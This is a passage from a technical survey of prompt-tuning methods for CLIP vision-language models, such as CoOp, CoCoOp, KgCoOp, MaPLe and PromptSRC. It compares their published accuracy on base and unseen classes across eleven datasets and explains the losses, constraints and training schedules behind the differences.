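Results from real datasets fit this account. Yao and colleagues measured how far CoOp's class vectors had moved from those of the hand-written prompt, and found that accuracy on unseen classes fell more on datasets where the vectors had moved further. DTD had both the largest distance and the largest relative loss, 20.63% in their runs. However, this is a correlation over only eleven datasets, and distance does not capture the direction of the movement, which also matters in the example above.

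Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, argue that tuning harms unseen classes by pushing similar base classes too far apart. During training, they lowered the score of each wrong class by an amount that grows with the similarity between its name and the correct one, so the loss requires less separation between similar classes. They report that adding this change to CoOp considerably improved accuracy on unseen classes and reduced accuracy on the base classes only slightly.

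### How much does training length explain?

If each update can worsen predictions for the unseen classes, longer training should worsen them further. Khattak and colleagues trained prompts in both of CLIP's encoders with the cross-entropy loss alone, and found that accuracy rose on the base classes and fell on the unseen ones as training went on. *Patch-Prompt Aligned Bayesian Prompt Tuning* reports the same trade-off with its own method.

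 In this 2023 paper, 50 more epochs on Flowers102 raised base accuracy by 1.21 points and lowered accuracy on unseen classes by 2.44. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

It is harder to say how much of CoOp's 11-point loss comes from training too long. Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp for 200 epochs at 16 shots in the original paper, or 50 on ImageNet. The CoCoOp paper gives a figure of ten epochs for CoCoOp but none for CoOp, so the schedule behind the 63.22% is uncertain. Two later groups ran CoOp again on the same eleven datasets:

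| Source of the CoOp result | Epochs | Base | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp paper | Not stated | 82.69 | 63.22 |
| Yao and colleagues | CoOp's original schedule | 82.63 | 67.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 80.82 | 69.68 |

If the CoCoOp paper used the original schedule, cutting training to ten epochs recovers 6.5 of the 11 points lost. Yao and colleagues say they also used that schedule, but compared with their result, ten epochs recovers only 1.7 points. Training length therefore explains between 15% and 59% of the loss. The two long runs differ by almost five points, and that difference must come from something else.

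The 63.22% may be unusually low. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) reports 63.06% for CoOp on the unseen classes of UCF101, close to the 64.47% that Yao and colleagues found and well above the 56.05% in the CoCoOp paper. Its base accuracy for CoOp on EuroSAT, 91.23%, is also closer to that of the long runs (about 92%) than to that of the ten-epoch run (83.73%). These results favour the lower estimate of the accuracy loss, although many papers still copy the 63.22% as CoOp's result.

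The results behind this average also vary widely between datasets. After ten epochs, CoOp beats zero-shot CLIP on the unseen classes of ImageNet, OxfordPets, Food101 and SUN397, by 1.6 points on ImageNet and about half a point or less on the others. But on FGVCAircraft it scores 16.80%, less than half of zero-shot CLIP's 36.29% and lower than in either long training run. Stopping early also sacrifices some of the gain on base classes, which is why Khattak and colleagues looked for another solution.

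### Two phases of few-shot training

Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, looked more closely at when accuracy on unseen classes starts to fall. They trained CLIP on 16 images per base class and repeatedly tested it on held-out images of both the base and the unseen classes. Their main experiment compared LoRA with two methods that retrain a small part of CLIP's existing weights, LayerNorm tuning and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds). It did not include prompt tuning.

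LayerNorm, or layer normalisation, is a step that transformers apply many times to keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. For a vector a with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), it computes

LayerNorm(a) = γ ⊙ (a − μ(a)) / σ(a) + β

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. LayerNorm tuning trains only the scales γ and the shifts β, about 61,000 numbers in both encoders together.

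On DTD and FGVCAircraft, all three methods first improved accuracy on both the base and the unseen classes. Then accuracy on the unseen classes began to fall while accuracy on the base classes kept rising. Farina and colleagues call this turning point the breakpoint and identify it from the test curves. On FGVCAircraft, LoRA reached it within the first 225 of 8,000 planned training steps, BitFit within 125 and LayerNorm tuning within 1,250.

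The early improvement is surprising, because nothing in the loss rewards accuracy on unseen classes. One plausible reason is that the quickest way to improve on a few textures or aircraft is to adapt to textures or aircraft in general. In the example, a larger s helped one pair of unseen classes in this way. Once these shared gains run out, the prompt can only improve further on the base classes by fitting details specific to them.

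The pattern also appeared on UCF101 and EuroSAT. On ImageNet and SUN397, however, accuracy with LayerNorm tuning levelled off without dropping on unseen classes. Farina and colleagues suggest that this method trains too few parameters to specialise when there are so many training images. On Food101 and OxfordPets, accuracy on the base classes levelled off or fell at about the same time as accuracy on the unseen classes, which looks like ordinary overfitting.

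### Switching to a classifier

Farina and colleagues built a method called Two-Stage Few-Shot Adaptation (2SFS) around the breakpoint. It tunes LayerNorm for the first 60% of the training steps and then freezes both encoders. The text encoder turns the base-class names into class vectors, and the remaining steps train these vectors directly as the weights of a linear classifier.

At test time, the model uses the trained vector for each base class. For an unseen class, it encodes the name with the text encoder from the end of the first stage. The second stage changes neither this encoder nor the image encoder, so however closely it fits the base classes, it cannot affect accuracy on unseen classes when the model chooses only among those classes.

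The total number of steps is 300 times the number of shots, or 4,800 at 16 shots. Farina and colleagues chose this number and the 60% split on ImageNet's validation images, then used them for every dataset and every version of CLIP. They also used the same template, "a photo of a {class}", throughout. Their averages over the eleven datasets, with published results for several other methods, were:

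| Method | Base | Unseen | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 85.32 | 70.63 | 77.28 |
| MMA (adapters in both encoders) | 83.20 | 76.80 | 79.87 |
| 2SFS with LayerNorm tuning | 85.55 | 75.48 | 80.20 |
| 2SFS with LoRA | 85.97 | 73.65 | 79.33 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| 2SFS with CoOp | 83.49 | 68.27 | 75.12 |

CLIP-LoRA and the LoRA version of 2SFS provide the most direct test of the idea, since both train the same kind of low-rank update. Switching to a classifier after 30% of the steps gained three points on unseen classes and lost nothing on base classes. The standard version of 2SFS has the highest H in the table, but it leads MMA by only 0.33 points, and MMA is more accurate on unseen classes. PromptSRC, which is not in the comparison, has an H of 79.97.

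2SFS also does well when all classes have training images. With 16 shots, its average accuracy is 82.9%, against 83.0% for CLIP-LoRA and 81.0% for MMA, and it is slightly ahead of CLIP-LoRA with two other versions of CLIP. In this test, the classifier stage raises accuracy by up to 11.2 points over the first stage, on FGVCAircraft. It lowers accuracy by 1.4 points on Food101 and 0.4 on OxfordPets, the two datasets where both groups of classes stopped improving at the same time.

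The benefit for CoOp is less certain. On unseen classes, 2SFS with CoOp scores five points higher than the CoCoOp paper's result, but only 0.3 points higher than the CoOp run by Yao and colleagues, and it remains six points below zero-shot CLIP. Farina and colleagues did not tune the switching point for prompts but reused the 30% they had chosen for LoRA, so a better choice might help. On EuroSAT, the two-stage version reduced CoOp's accuracy on unseen classes from 54.74% to 50.76%.

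Even the standard version of 2SFS does not always keep CLIP's accuracy on unseen classes. It beats zero-shot CLIP by 1.3 points with ViT-B/16, but falls about half a point short with the weaker ViT-B/32 and the stronger ViT-L/14. Zero-shot CLIP uses prompt templates written for each dataset, which may account for some of this shortfall.

Fixed settings can also make the switch come at the wrong time. At 16 shots, the first stage always lasts 2,880 steps, whether the base classes have 8,000 training images, as on ImageNet, or 80, as on EuroSAT. On EuroSAT, 2,880 steps is well past the breakpoint, and 2SFS scores 67.09% on unseen classes. With four shots, the first stage lasts only 720 steps and 2SFS scores 75.10%, despite the smaller training set. When Farina and colleagues used one image per step instead of 32 at 16 shots, H on EuroSAT rose from 79.29 to 84.32.

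Farina and colleagues found these problems from test results, which a user would not have. Locating the breakpoint requires labelled images of the unseen classes, and a user who had them could train on them. The paper leaves open how to choose the switching point for a new dataset without such labels.

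## Does making the prompt depend on the image help with unseen classes?

Zhou and colleagues attributed CoOp's poor results on unseen classes to its static context, so they designed CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), which adjusts the context to each image. CoCoOp is more accurate than CoOp on unseen classes, but later experiments suggest that adjusting the context to the image contributes little to this improvement.

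### How CoCoOp works

CoCoOp keeps CoOp's M context vectors and adds a small network h with parameters θ, called the Meta-Net. The network takes the vector x that CLIP's image encoder produces for the image and outputs a vector π, which has the same length as a word embedding. CoCoOp adds π to every context vector:

π = h_θ(x)

v_m(x) = v_m + π, for m = 1 … M

tᵢ(x) = (v₁(x), …, v_M(x), cᵢ)

Everything after this step works as in CoOp, but each image gets its own text classifier because the prompts depend on x. CLIP therefore compares each of two photographs of the same dog with its own, slightly different set of class vectors.

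The Meta-Net has two layers. The first compresses the image vector from 512 numbers to 32 and sets negative values to zero, and the second expands the result back to 512. With four context vectors, CoCoOp has about 35,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2,048 for CoOp. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss and updates the Meta-Net's parameters θ together with the context vectors.

Zhou and colleagues expected an image-dependent prompt to reduce overfitting because the context would have to characterise each image, much as a caption does, rather than serve one particular set of classes. They argued that this shifts the focus of training to the task as a whole. However, the loss is still computed over only the base classes, so π is useful in training only if it helps to separate them, however well it describes the image. The Meta-Net is also trained without any images of unseen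 classes.

### How much does CoCoOp gain?

CoCoOp averages 80.47% on base classes and 71.69% on unseen ones, for a harmonic mean (H) of 75.83. It beats CoOp on the unseen classes of all eleven datasets, and by more than ten points on five of them. But it is less accurate than CoOp on the base classes of nine datasets, with the largest drop on StanfordCars (7.6 points).

Zero-shot CLIP is still better on unseen classes, with an average of 74.22%. CoCoOp falls short of it on seven datasets:

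| Dataset | Unseen, zero-shot CLIP | Unseen, CoCoOp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 36.29 | 23.71 | −12.58 |
| Flowers102 | 77.80 | 71.75 | −6.05 |
| UCF101 | 77.50 | 73.45 | −4.05 |
| EuroSAT | 64.05 | 60.04 | −4.01 |
| DTD | 59.90 | 56.00 | −3.90 |
| StanfordCars | 74.89 | 73.59 | −1.30 |
| Caltech101 | 94.00 | 93.81 | −0.19 |

On the other four, CoCoOp is ahead by 2.3 points (ImageNet), 1.5 (SUN397), 0.4 (OxfordPets) and 0.1 (Food101).

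CoCoOp has far more trainable parameters than CoOp, which could have explained its higher accuracy on unseen classes. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained a CoOp with 60 context vectors (30,720 parameters) on ImageNet. It scored 65.34% on the unseen classes, below both the usual CoOp (67.88%) and CoCoOp (70.43%). In the MaPLe paper, Khattak and colleagues enlarged CoCoOp's Meta-Net until CoCoOp had about as many parameters as MaPLe, roughly a hundred times the original number, but accuracy on unseen classes rose by only 0.33 points.

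Training time is a more serious problem for the comparison. CoCoOp trains for ten epochs, whereas CoOp's default is 200. Khattak and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary CoOp for ten epochs, in batches of four images:

| Method | Base | Unseen | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, as first reported on this test | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoOp, ten epochs | 80.85 | 70.02 | 75.04 |
| CoCoOp, ten epochs | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |
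| CoCoOp with enlarged Meta-Net | 80.14 | 72.02 | 75.86 |

CoCoOp had beaten CoOp by 8.5 points on unseen classes. The shorter training recovers 6.8 of those points for CoOp without making the prompt depend on the image. CoCoOp still leads by 1.7 points on unseen classes, and CoOp is slightly better on the base classes.

CoCoOp leads the ten-epoch CoOp run from Zhang and colleagues by 2.0 points. About 85% of that lead comes from FGVCAircraft, DTD and StanfordCars. On the other eight datasets, its average lead is only 0.4 points. The results come from separate papers, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap.

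### The cost of a classifier for every image

CoOp's class vectors do not depend on the image, so the text encoder processes each class's prompt only once. CoCoOp has to process every prompt again for each image. To classify 1,000 images into 200 classes, CoOp encodes 200 prompts and CoCoOp encodes 200,000.

In the PromptSRC paper, Khattak and colleagues measured speeds on SUN397 of 15 images per second for CoCoOp and 1,344 for CoOp. Ten epochs of training took 40 minutes for CoCoOp and 10 for CoOp on the same type of graphics card. CoCoOp also needs a lot of memory during training, so Zhou and colleagues trained it on one image at a time.

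The speed gap depends on batch size, because CoOp can run the text encoder once for a whole batch of images. The MaPLe paper's similar figures (15 and 1,353 images per second) are for batches of 100. CoOp's advantage could be even larger in practice, since a user can store its class vectors and stop running the text encoder.

### Replacing the image with noise

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether CoCoOp benefits from the image. They kept the Meta-Net but gave it four other inputs in place of the image vector, and compared average accuracy over the eleven datasets:

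| Input to the Meta-Net | Data needed for unseen classes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One random vector, the same for all images | None | Better than CoCoOp on base and unseen classes |
| Task average: the mean of all image vectors in the task | Images from the unseen classes | Better than CoCoOp by a clear margin |
| Class average: the mean image vector of each class | Labelled images of every unseen class | Better than the task average |
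| Class name, encoded by CLIP's text encoder | Only the names | Close to the class average |

The result with noise is the strongest evidence against the original explanation. The random vector ζ stays the same throughout training and testing, so after training h_θ(ζ) is constant, and so are the context vectors v_m + h_θ(ζ). This version of CoCoOp therefore has a static prompt, which CoOp could in principle have learned, yet it did better than the version that adapts its prompt to each image.

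The Meta-Net could still matter because changing its output moves all the context vectors together, so gradient descent may arrive at a different context from the one CoOp finds. The noise experiment does not show how large this effect is, or why it would favour unseen classes.

The two kinds of average are not practical options because they require images of the unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues included them only to find out what kind of information would be useful if it were available. Only the class average would need those images to be individually labelled. The class name is the only informative input of the four that is always available for a new class.

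There is little support for the claim that unseen classes need a prompt adapted to each image. CoCoOp improves on the original CoOp, but most of the improvement also appears when CoOp trains for less time, and a static prompt can match or beat the rest. The noise result comes from a single group, which used it to motivate its own method. However, the ten-epoch CoOp result in the MaPLe paper supports the same conclusion, and that experiment had a different purpose.

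CoCoOp's design may also limit what the image can contribute. The same π goes into every class's prompt, so "wind farm" and "train railway" always get the same context for a given image. An input based on the class can give them different contexts.

### Other ways of adapting to the image

CoCoOp's idea may be sound but its use of a single vector for the whole image too crude, since that vector mixes the object with the background. *CoPL* (Goswami, Karanam and colleagues, 2023) uses the vectors of individual image patches instead. For each patch, it computes how relevant each context vector is and takes a weighted average of them. It then adds the averages from all patches to the prompt.

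Goswami and colleagues report that CoPL averages 75.6% on unseen classes, which would beat zero-shot CLIP. But their eleven separate results average only 70.1%, which is below CoCoOp, mainly because they list 34.2% for EuroSAT. Without that dataset, CoPL is 0.9 points better than CoCoOp and 1.5 points worse than zero-shot CLIP.

Another image-dependent method, which learns a probability distribution over prompts, reached 74.83% accuracy on unseen classes when Zhang and colleagues ran it. That is 0.6 points above zero-shot CLIP, so making the prompt depend on the image does not always lower accuracy on unseen classes. However, its accuracy on the base classes was 77.51%, more than three points below CoOp's after ten epochs.

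A model can also adjust how strongly it uses each prompt vector by multiplying the vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. In *When Adaptation Fails*, Fang, Zhang and Wang (2026) added gates to CoOp, CoCoOp and an extended version of MaPLe, and found that the gates hardly adapted.

In their version of CoCoOp, the gate for context vector m is

gate_m(x) = σ(a_m · x + b_m)

where a_m and b_m are learned and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After training, the gates averaged 0.499, almost exactly the 0.5 that σ gives for an input of zero. An average could hide differences between images, but the gradients that reached these gates were tiny, on the order of a millionth. H on ImageNet was 73.02 without gates and 72.98 with them. On EuroSAT it fell from 72.98 to 71.07, but with a spread between runs of 4.8 and 8.7 points, that difference means little.

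Most of the paper is about the extended MaPLe, whose gates are learned numbers that do not depend on the image. On ImageNet, the prompt gradients were about 320 times as large as the gate gradients. Fang and colleagues tried changes including a learning rate 50 times higher for the gates, different starting values, another optimiser and a separate gate training phase, but none produced useful variation. Fixing all the gates fully open gave the same accuracy, to two decimal places, as learning them on all three datasets tested.

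The gates were not necessary for the improvement on EuroSAT. The gated model reached an H of 76.14, against 68.33 for MaPLe, but a model with the same number of extra parameters and no gates reached 80.60. Another that used ordinary regularisation (dropout and weight decay) instead of adaptive gates reached 80.77.

Fang and colleagues attribute the small gradients partly to the sigmoid, whose derivative σ(1 − σ) is at most 0.25. When the gate is at 0.5, that explains a factor of four, far less than the factor of 320 they measured. Gates that ignore the image are also unlikely to help much, because they multiply a learned vector by a learned constant, and training can already change the vector's length directly. Only the CoCoOp version tests adaptation to the image, so the paper's evidence on that question is narrower than its evidence on gates.

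### Prompts that depend on the class name

After finding that class names were a better input than images, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called Class-adaptive Prompt Tuning, or CaPT. It encodes the name of class i as a vector eᵢ, using CLIP's text encoder, and passes this to a small network:

v_m(eᵢ) = v_m + h(eᵢ)

CaPT gives every class its own context and, unlike the version of CoOp with separate contexts, can generate one for any new class from its name. The class vectors stay the same for all images, so CaPT avoids recomputing them each time, which is CoCoOp's main computational burden. Adding CaPT to CoOp lengthened a 6,161-second training run by four seconds.

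CaPT also includes the modified loss mentioned earlier, which requires less separation between similar base classes, but most of CaPT's benefit comes from the class names. With CoOp as the starting point, the class names raised accuracy on unseen classes from 69.68% to 72.94%, and the modified loss raised it further to 73.92%.

Zhang and colleagues added CaPT to five methods, each trained for ten epochs. Besides CoOp and KgCoOp, these were ProGrad, which keeps each update consistent with the hand-written prompt, DAPT, which spreads the class vectors apart, and DePT, an earlier method by the same group:

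| Method | Base, without → with CaPT | Unseen, without → with CaPT | Gain in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 80.82 → 81.32 | 69.68 → 73.92 | 2.60 |
| KgCoOp | 81.08 → 81.50 | 73.28 → 74.47 | 0.85 |
| ProGrad | 79.33 → 80.12 | 73.27 → 75.51 | 1.57 |
| DAPT | 80.58 → 80.75 | 66.23 → 72.86 | 3.89 |
| DePT | 83.64 → 83.99 | 74.58 → 75.70 | 0.78 |

All five methods improve on both sets of classes. The mean gain in H is 1.94 points. The paper's introduction gives it as 2.60, but that is the gain for CoOp alone. The best combination, DePT with CaPT, has an H of 79.63, slightly below PromptSRC's published 79.97.

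The gains on unseen classes vary a lot between datasets. FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT account for 59% of CoOp's gain. For KgCoOp, accuracy on EuroSAT's five unseen classes rises by 15.2 points, while the average over the other ten datasets falls by 0.2. None of the five methods improves accuracy on ImageNet's unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of the modified loss using test results on the same eleven datasets, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

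The type of name vector also affects accuracy. With general-purpose word vectors (FastText, GloVe and Wikipedia2Vec), CoOp with CaPT scored between 71.3% and 71.9% on unseen classes, at least two points lower than with CLIP's text encoder. CaPT therefore seems to benefit from what CLIP has already learned about a class, not merely from having a different context for each one.

An earlier method uses CLIP's knowledge in a similar way. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *TCP*, took the class vector from CLIP's hand-written prompt and passed it through a two-layer network to get four prompt vectors for that class. These vectors enter the text encoder at its eighth layer, where they replace the first four vectors in the sequence. The method also keeps an ordinary shared context at the input. Its loss is

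L = cross-entropy + 8 · ‖W_CLIP − W‖²

where W contains the class vectors of the tuned model and W_CLIP those of the hand-written prompt. The second term is the constraint from KgCoOp.

TCP scored 84.13% on base classes and 75.36% on unseen ones, compared with 80.73% and 73.60% for KgCoOp. Removing the shared context lowered H only from 79.51 to 79.36. TCP also trained quickly, taking 6.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for CoOp and 43 for PromptSRC.

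On unseen classes, TCP is 1.1 points better than zero-shot CLIP on average, but this lead again depends heavily on EuroSAT and falls to 0.2 points without it. TCP needs good text vectors from CLIP, and Yao and colleagues say the ones for FGVCAircraft are too weak. TCP scores 34.43% on the unseen aircraft classes, below zero-shot CLIP's 36.29%.

Researchers are still adding class information to prompts, but this may help stronger methods less. When *Plug-and-play Class-aware Knowledge Injection for Prompt Learning with Visual-Language Model* (2026) added it to PromptSRC, accuracy on unseen classes changed by −0.2 to +1.1 points on five datasets.

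Yao and colleagues also added TCP's network to CoOp without the constraint. Together with the published results for CoOp and KgCoOp, this allows a comparison of the two ingredients by their average accuracy on unseen classes:

| | Shared context only | With class-name prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 67.99 (CoOp) | 70.17 |
| With the constraint | 73.60 (KgCoOp) | 75.36 (TCP) |

Basing the prompt on class names adds about two points in either case. Keeping the class vectors close to those of the hand-written prompt adds more than five points. Without that constraint, even a prompt based on class names scores four points below zero-shot CLIP.

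## Does holding the prompt close to the frozen model preserve accuracy on unseen classes?

Zero-shot CLIP is more accurate than CoOp on unseen classes, so a tuned prompt that still behaves much like a hand-written one should lose less accuracy there. But a prompt kept too close to the hand-written one learns little about the task. The methods in this section differ in what they hold close to the frozen model (CLIP without learned prompts) and how tightly.

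### Two constraints on text prompts

KgCoOp trains the same context vectors as CoOp, with one extra term in the loss. Yao and colleagues put each base-class name into a hand-written prompt and run CLIP's text encoder once to get a fixed vector wᵢ^CLIP. During training, they penalise the mean squared distance between these vectors and the learned ones:

L = cross-entropy + λ · (1/K) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ^CLIP‖²

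Here K is the number of base classes, and λ is 8 for all datasets. The penalty adds almost no computation, so KgCoOp trains as fast as CoOp.

Without the penalty, the mean squared distance on ImageNet was 0.18, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 25° between vectors of length 1. It fell to 0.038 at λ = 1 and to 0.006, or about 4°, at λ = 8. The harmonic mean H rose from 75.38 without the penalty to 76.18 at λ = 1 and 77.00 at λ = 8, so the lighter penalty gave about half of the improvement. At λ = 10, H fell to 76.79.

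KgCoOp with λ = 0 is the same method as CoOp, yet it has an H of 75.38, while the paper's main results give CoOp 74.60. About a third of KgCoOp's reported 2.4-point lead over CoOp may therefore come from something other than the penalty.

Like the cross-entropy, the penalty covers only the base classes. It protects unseen classes indirectly, because all classes share one context. A context that keeps the base-class vectors near their original positions will usually do the same for the others. In the two-dimensional example above, cross-entropy kept increasing the scale s, and the model began to misclassify the unseen class D once s passed 2.3. With KgCoOp's penalty at λ = 8, training would stop at about s = 1.03, and the model would still classify D correctly. But other pairs of unseen classes would lose most of the benefit of a larger s.

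Yao and colleagues added the same penalty to CoCoOp and to ProGrad, another early constraint. Averaged over the eleven datasets, the results were:

| Method | Base, without → with penalty | Unseen, without → with penalty | H, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp (with penalty: KgCoOp) | 82.63 → 80.73 | 67.99 → 73.60 | 74.60 → 77.00 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 → 77.96 | 71.69 → 74.75 | 75.83 → 76.32 |
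| ProGrad | 82.48 → 78.64 | 70.75 → 74.72 | 76.16 → 76.63 |

All three gain accuracy on unseen classes and lose it on base classes, and for CoCoOp and ProGrad the two changes nearly cancel out in H. KgCoOp is still 0.6 points below zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes. It beats zero-shot CLIP on seven of the eleven datasets but trails it by 4.9 points on DTD, 3.1 on Flowers102 and 2.7 on FGVCAircraft.

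ProGrad limits the direction of each update, not the distance from the starting point. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, compute two gradients at every step. G_d is the gradient of the usual cross-entropy. G_g is the gradient of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between zero-shot CLIP's class probabilities and those of the tuned model. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The update then uses

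G = G_d, if G_d · G_g ≥ 0

G = G_d − λ (G_d · G_g / ‖G_g‖²) G_g, otherwise

Suppose a prompt had only two parameters, with G_d = (2, −1) and G_g = (0, 1). The dot product of the two gradients is −1, so a step that lowers the cross-entropy would raise the divergence from CLIP. With λ = 1, the rule removes the conflicting part and leaves (2, 0), so the prompt still learns from the labels, but only in the direction that doesn't affect agreement with CLIP.

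This is exactly true only for very small steps, and the rule does not pull back a prompt that has already drifted. That may be why ProGrad was the looser of the two constraints. In the runs by Yao and colleagues, CoOp was 6.2 points below zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes. ProGrad recovered 2.8 of those points while losing almost no accuracy on the base classes, and KgCoOp recovered 5.6 but lost 1.9 points on the base classes. ProGrad did better in its own paper, which used four images per class and the weaker ResNet-50 encoder. There it matched zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes (65.96% against 65.91%), while CoOp scored 61.26%.

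A simpler approach, ordinary knowledge distillation, adds the KL divergence to the loss with a fixed weight. Zhu and colleagues tried five weights in the few-shot test. With one image per class, the best weight reached 61.52% accuracy, compared with 59.46% for CoOp and 62.61% for ProGrad. With 16 images per class, none of the five beat CoOp's 73.49%, and the heaviest weight reduced accuracy to 65.42%, while ProGrad reached 74.28%. Distillation always pulls the model towards CLIP's predictions, however many labels contradict them, whereas ProGrad only blocks movement away from those predictions.

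### Prompts in both encoders

Text prompts do not change the image vectors. In the PromptSRC paper, Khattak and colleagues began with a more flexible design, independent deep prompts, which adds separate learned vectors to the first nine layers of both the text and image encoders. Trained with cross-entropy alone, it averaged 84.21% accuracy on the base classes, higher than CoOp, but 71.79% on the unseen classes, 2.4 points below zero-shot CLIP.

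MaPLe connects the two sets of prompts. It learns two text vectors per layer, P_k, and computes the image prompts from them with a linear layer F_k, which turns 512 numbers into 768:

P̃_k = F_k(P_k)

Gradients from the image encoder therefore also change the text prompts. Khattak and colleagues argue that this coupling stops the two encoders from adapting separately. MaPLe averaged 82.28% on base classes and 75.14% on unseen ones. That looks like a gain of more than three points on unseen classes from the coupling, but the MaPLe paper also tested independent prompts, with other training settings, and the difference was much smaller:

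| Prompts | Results from | Base | Unseen | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, image encoder only | MaPLe paper | 80.24 | 73.43 | 76.68 |
| Deep, text encoder only | MaPLe paper | 81.72 | 73.81 | 77.56 |
| Deep, both encoders, independent | MaPLe paper | 82.15 | 74.07 | 77.90 |
| MaPLe | MaPLe paper | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |
| Deep, both encoders, independent | PromptSRC paper | 84.21 | 71.79 | 77.51 |

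In the MaPLe paper, coupling adds 1.07 points on unseen classes. The two versions of independent prompts differ by 2.28 points, so the training settings matter about twice as much as the coupling. MaPLe trains for five epochs with two vectors per layer, while the PromptSRC paper uses 20 epochs and four vectors. Khattak and colleagues found that longer prompts reduced MaPLe's accuracy on unseen classes but left its base accuracy about the same.

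It is also unclear why the coupling should help. A linear layer of this size can map two given text vectors to practically any two image vectors, so it does not restrict which prompts can be combined. It can only change the path gradient descent takes. The linear layers account for nearly all of MaPLe's 3.55 million trainable parameters, but a user could discard them after training and keep only the 23,040 numbers that make up the prompts.

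MaPLe was the first method in this line of work to beat zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy on unseen classes, with a lead of 0.9 points. Almost all of that lead comes from EuroSAT, where MaPLe gains 9.2 points. Its average gain over the other ten datasets is 0.1 points.

### How PromptSRC works

PromptSRC keeps the independent deep prompts and holds the whole model close to CLIP in several ways. For each training image, it computes an image vector f_p with the learned prompts and another, f, without them. It does the same for the class names, which gives the text vectors g_p and g. Since CLIP's weights never change, both versions come from the same model. The loss is

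L = cross-entropy + 10 · ‖f_p − f‖₁ + 25 · ‖g_p − g‖₁ + KL(p_tuned, p_frozen)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between corresponding coordinates (the L1 distance), and the last term compares the class probabilities of the tuned and frozen models. Khattak and colleagues use the weights 10 and 25 for every dataset.

Take an image from a two-class problem. The frozen model gives the correct class a probability of 60%. One candidate prompt raises this to 80% with small changes to the vectors, and another raises it to 95% with larger ones:

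| | Frozen model | Moderate prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct class | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| L1 distance, image vectors | 0 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| L1 distance, text vectors | 0 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Image penalty (× 10) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Text penalty (× 25) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| KL term | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Total loss | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

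Cross-entropy alone favours the aggressive prompt. The combined loss favours the moderate one and ranks the aggressive prompt below no tuning at all.

Khattak and colleagues compute the text vector g by putting the class name into 60 templates from the CLIP paper, such as "a blurry photo of a {class}" and "the origami {class}", and averaging the resulting vectors. They use many templates because a class has 16 different training images but only one name. The list is the same for every dataset, even the satellite images. The vector g is only a target during training, and at test time the model uses its learned prompt.

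PromptSRC also averages the prompts across training epochs. Early prompts are still close to their random starting values, and late ones are the most specialised for the base classes, so the average gives most weight to epochs in between. Epoch t gets a Gaussian weight proportional to exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²). In the test on unseen classes, training lasts 20 epochs, with μ = 15 and σ² = 1. Epoch 15 therefore gets about 40% of the weight, epochs 14 and 16 get 24% each, and epochs 13 and 17 get 5% each. In practice, this averages five neighbouring epochs and is probably not very different from stopping at epoch 15. The method stores only one extra copy of the prompts, which it updates after each epoch.

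### What each part adds

Khattak and colleagues added the parts one at a time and averaged the results over the eleven datasets:

| Version | Base | Unseen | H | Change on unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent deep prompts | 84.21 | 71.79 | 77.51 | |
| + consistency losses (L1 and KL) | 84.21 | 75.38 | 79.55 | +3.59 |
| + Gaussian average of prompts | 84.16 | 75.69 | 79.70 | +0.31 |
| + 60 text templates (full PromptSRC) | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 | +0.41 |

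The consistency losses account for 83% of the total gain on unseen classes. They raise accuracy by 0.9 to 10.4 points on ten of the eleven datasets and lower it by 0.2 points on OxfordPets. The templates add 4.0 points on EuroSAT but an average of only 0.05 points on the other ten datasets, and they lower accuracy on four of those.

Most of the benefit of the consistency losses comes from the penalties on the vectors. With these penalties and no KL term, accuracy on unseen classes is 74.99%. The type of distance makes little difference. Replacing the L1 distance with a squared distance gives 74.68%, and cosine similarity gives 74.51%.

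Average accuracy on the base classes hardly changes from row to row, whereas KgCoOp lost almost two points there. Deep prompts in both encoders have more than 20 times as many trainable parameters as KgCoOp. Many settings of these parameters may fit the base classes about equally well, and the penalties then favour one that stays close to CLIP. With fewer parameters, KgCoOp is less able to fit the base classes while staying close to CLIP.

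The Gaussian weights are not clearly the best choice, because changing the weighting mainly trades accuracy on one group of classes for accuracy on the other. A plain average of the prompts from all epochs scores 76.47% on unseen classes, 0.37 points higher than the Gaussian weights, but 83.50% on base classes, 0.76 points lower. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies (H) is only 0.14 points higher with the Gaussian weights (79.97 against 79.83). On ImageNet, moving the peak of the Gaussian to a later epoch raises base accuracy and slightly lowers accuracy on unseen classes.

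The full method beats MaPLe by 1.98 points on base classes and 0.96 on unseen ones. It beats zero-shot CLIP on the unseen classes of ten datasets, though by less than 0.1 points on three. Its average lead over zero-shot CLIP is 1.88 points, or 1.08 without EuroSAT, so the lead depends less on that dataset than MaPLe's does.

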